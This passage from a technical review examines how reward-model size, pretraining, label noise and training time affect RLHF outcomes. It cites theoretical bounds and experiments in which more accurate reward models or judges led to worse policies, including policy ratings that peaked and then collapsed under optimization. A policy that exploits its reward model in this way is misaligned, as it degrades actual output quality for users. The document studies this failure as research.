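*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* approaches noisy preferences theoretically. In its simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each response has probability $p$ of being a suitable answer to a new prompt. Suppose there are $M$ comparisons and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point may not exceed $d^2$. The paper proves that no method can then raise the average true reward by more than

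$$s\sqrt{2\min\{d^2,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This limit is the same whether the labels are perfect or follow Bradley–Terry probabilities. It rises from about 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations when the number of comparisons grows from 30,000 to 300,000, if $p$ is 1 percent and the KL limit is loose. The paper also proves that, given enough comparisons, some method can come within a constant factor of a similar expression. With noisy labels, this constant depends on how noisy they are relative to $s$, so random errors can reduce the guaranteed improvement but don't change how it grows with more data.

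Neither result accounts for the size of the reward model. The upper limit applies to every method, so it is the same for a large network as for a small one. The proof for noisy labels uses a method with no network that could memorize random errors in the labels. It chooses about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair once, and scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins. With 300,000 comparisons, each of 774 responses would be compared with 773 others, enough for the errors to average out.

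The paper's experiments do use networks, and each response appears in only one comparison, as in most preference datasets. The experiments include noisy labels for the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but only perfect labels for the 4-billion-parameter model. The analysis tests whether the gold score grows with the number of comparisons as predicted. For best-of-$n$ with noisy labels, the predicted curve explained 95 percent of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 96 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. These percentages measure how well the curve's shape fits, so a model could match it closely and still reach a lower gold score.

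### Pretraining, policy quality and training time

Differences in pretraining probably explain much of the advantage of large reward models. Stiennon et al., Gao et al., Raychev et al. and CodeScaler all compared language models of different sizes, so both capacity and pretrained knowledge varied. Tien et al. varied capacity in models without pretraining and found that larger size did not reliably help.

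The SelectiveRM experiments changed little besides the pretrained features. Under standard training, a small head made smaller errors when it used features from a frozen 72-billion-parameter language model than when it used features from a frozen 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model gave the head more features, which increased the head's capacity somewhat, but the language model's billions of additional parameters were frozen and could not memorize any labels.

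The choice of measure also matters, because a reward model that predicts preferences more accurately can still lead to a worse policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges led to policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the direct judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge, then fell to 501 in the reasoning case. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be responsible. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator of quality was inconclusive overall.

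In the robot experiments, Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for the reaching task that predicted 96.6 percent of test preferences correctly, but a policy trained on it succeeded only 10 percent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 83 percent of the time.

In another of their experiments, reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse behavior than models with 98.5 percent. The more accurate models had trained on more comparisons, so this result concerns noisy preferences and the amount of data rather than capacity. In a related test, where a simulated teacher mislabeled just under 3 percent of the pairs, adding data also appeared to make the policy worse. Held-out accuracy, which Stiennon and colleagues used for their scaling result, might therefore miss some of the harm that a larger reward model does.

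Effective complexity can also change while the number of parameters stays the same. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against versions of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. Some intermediate versions led to better policies than later ones that were more accurate on the fixed test. The versions had the same capacity and pretraining and differed only in how long they were trained, but the extra training may not have made the judge memorize labels.

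The InstructGPT paper reports a more conventional form of overfitting. Training its 6-billion-parameter reward model for several passes over the data clearly worsened the validation loss. A held-out test was enough to detect this problem, but relying on one would have meant choosing the wrong version of Raychev and colleagues' judge.

Choosing a smaller language model reduces capacity, but it usually also loses useful pretrained features, and double descent shows that it may not reduce overfitting. Stopping training earlier keeps those features and still limits how closely the reward model can fit individual labels, so it addresses noisy preferences more directly.
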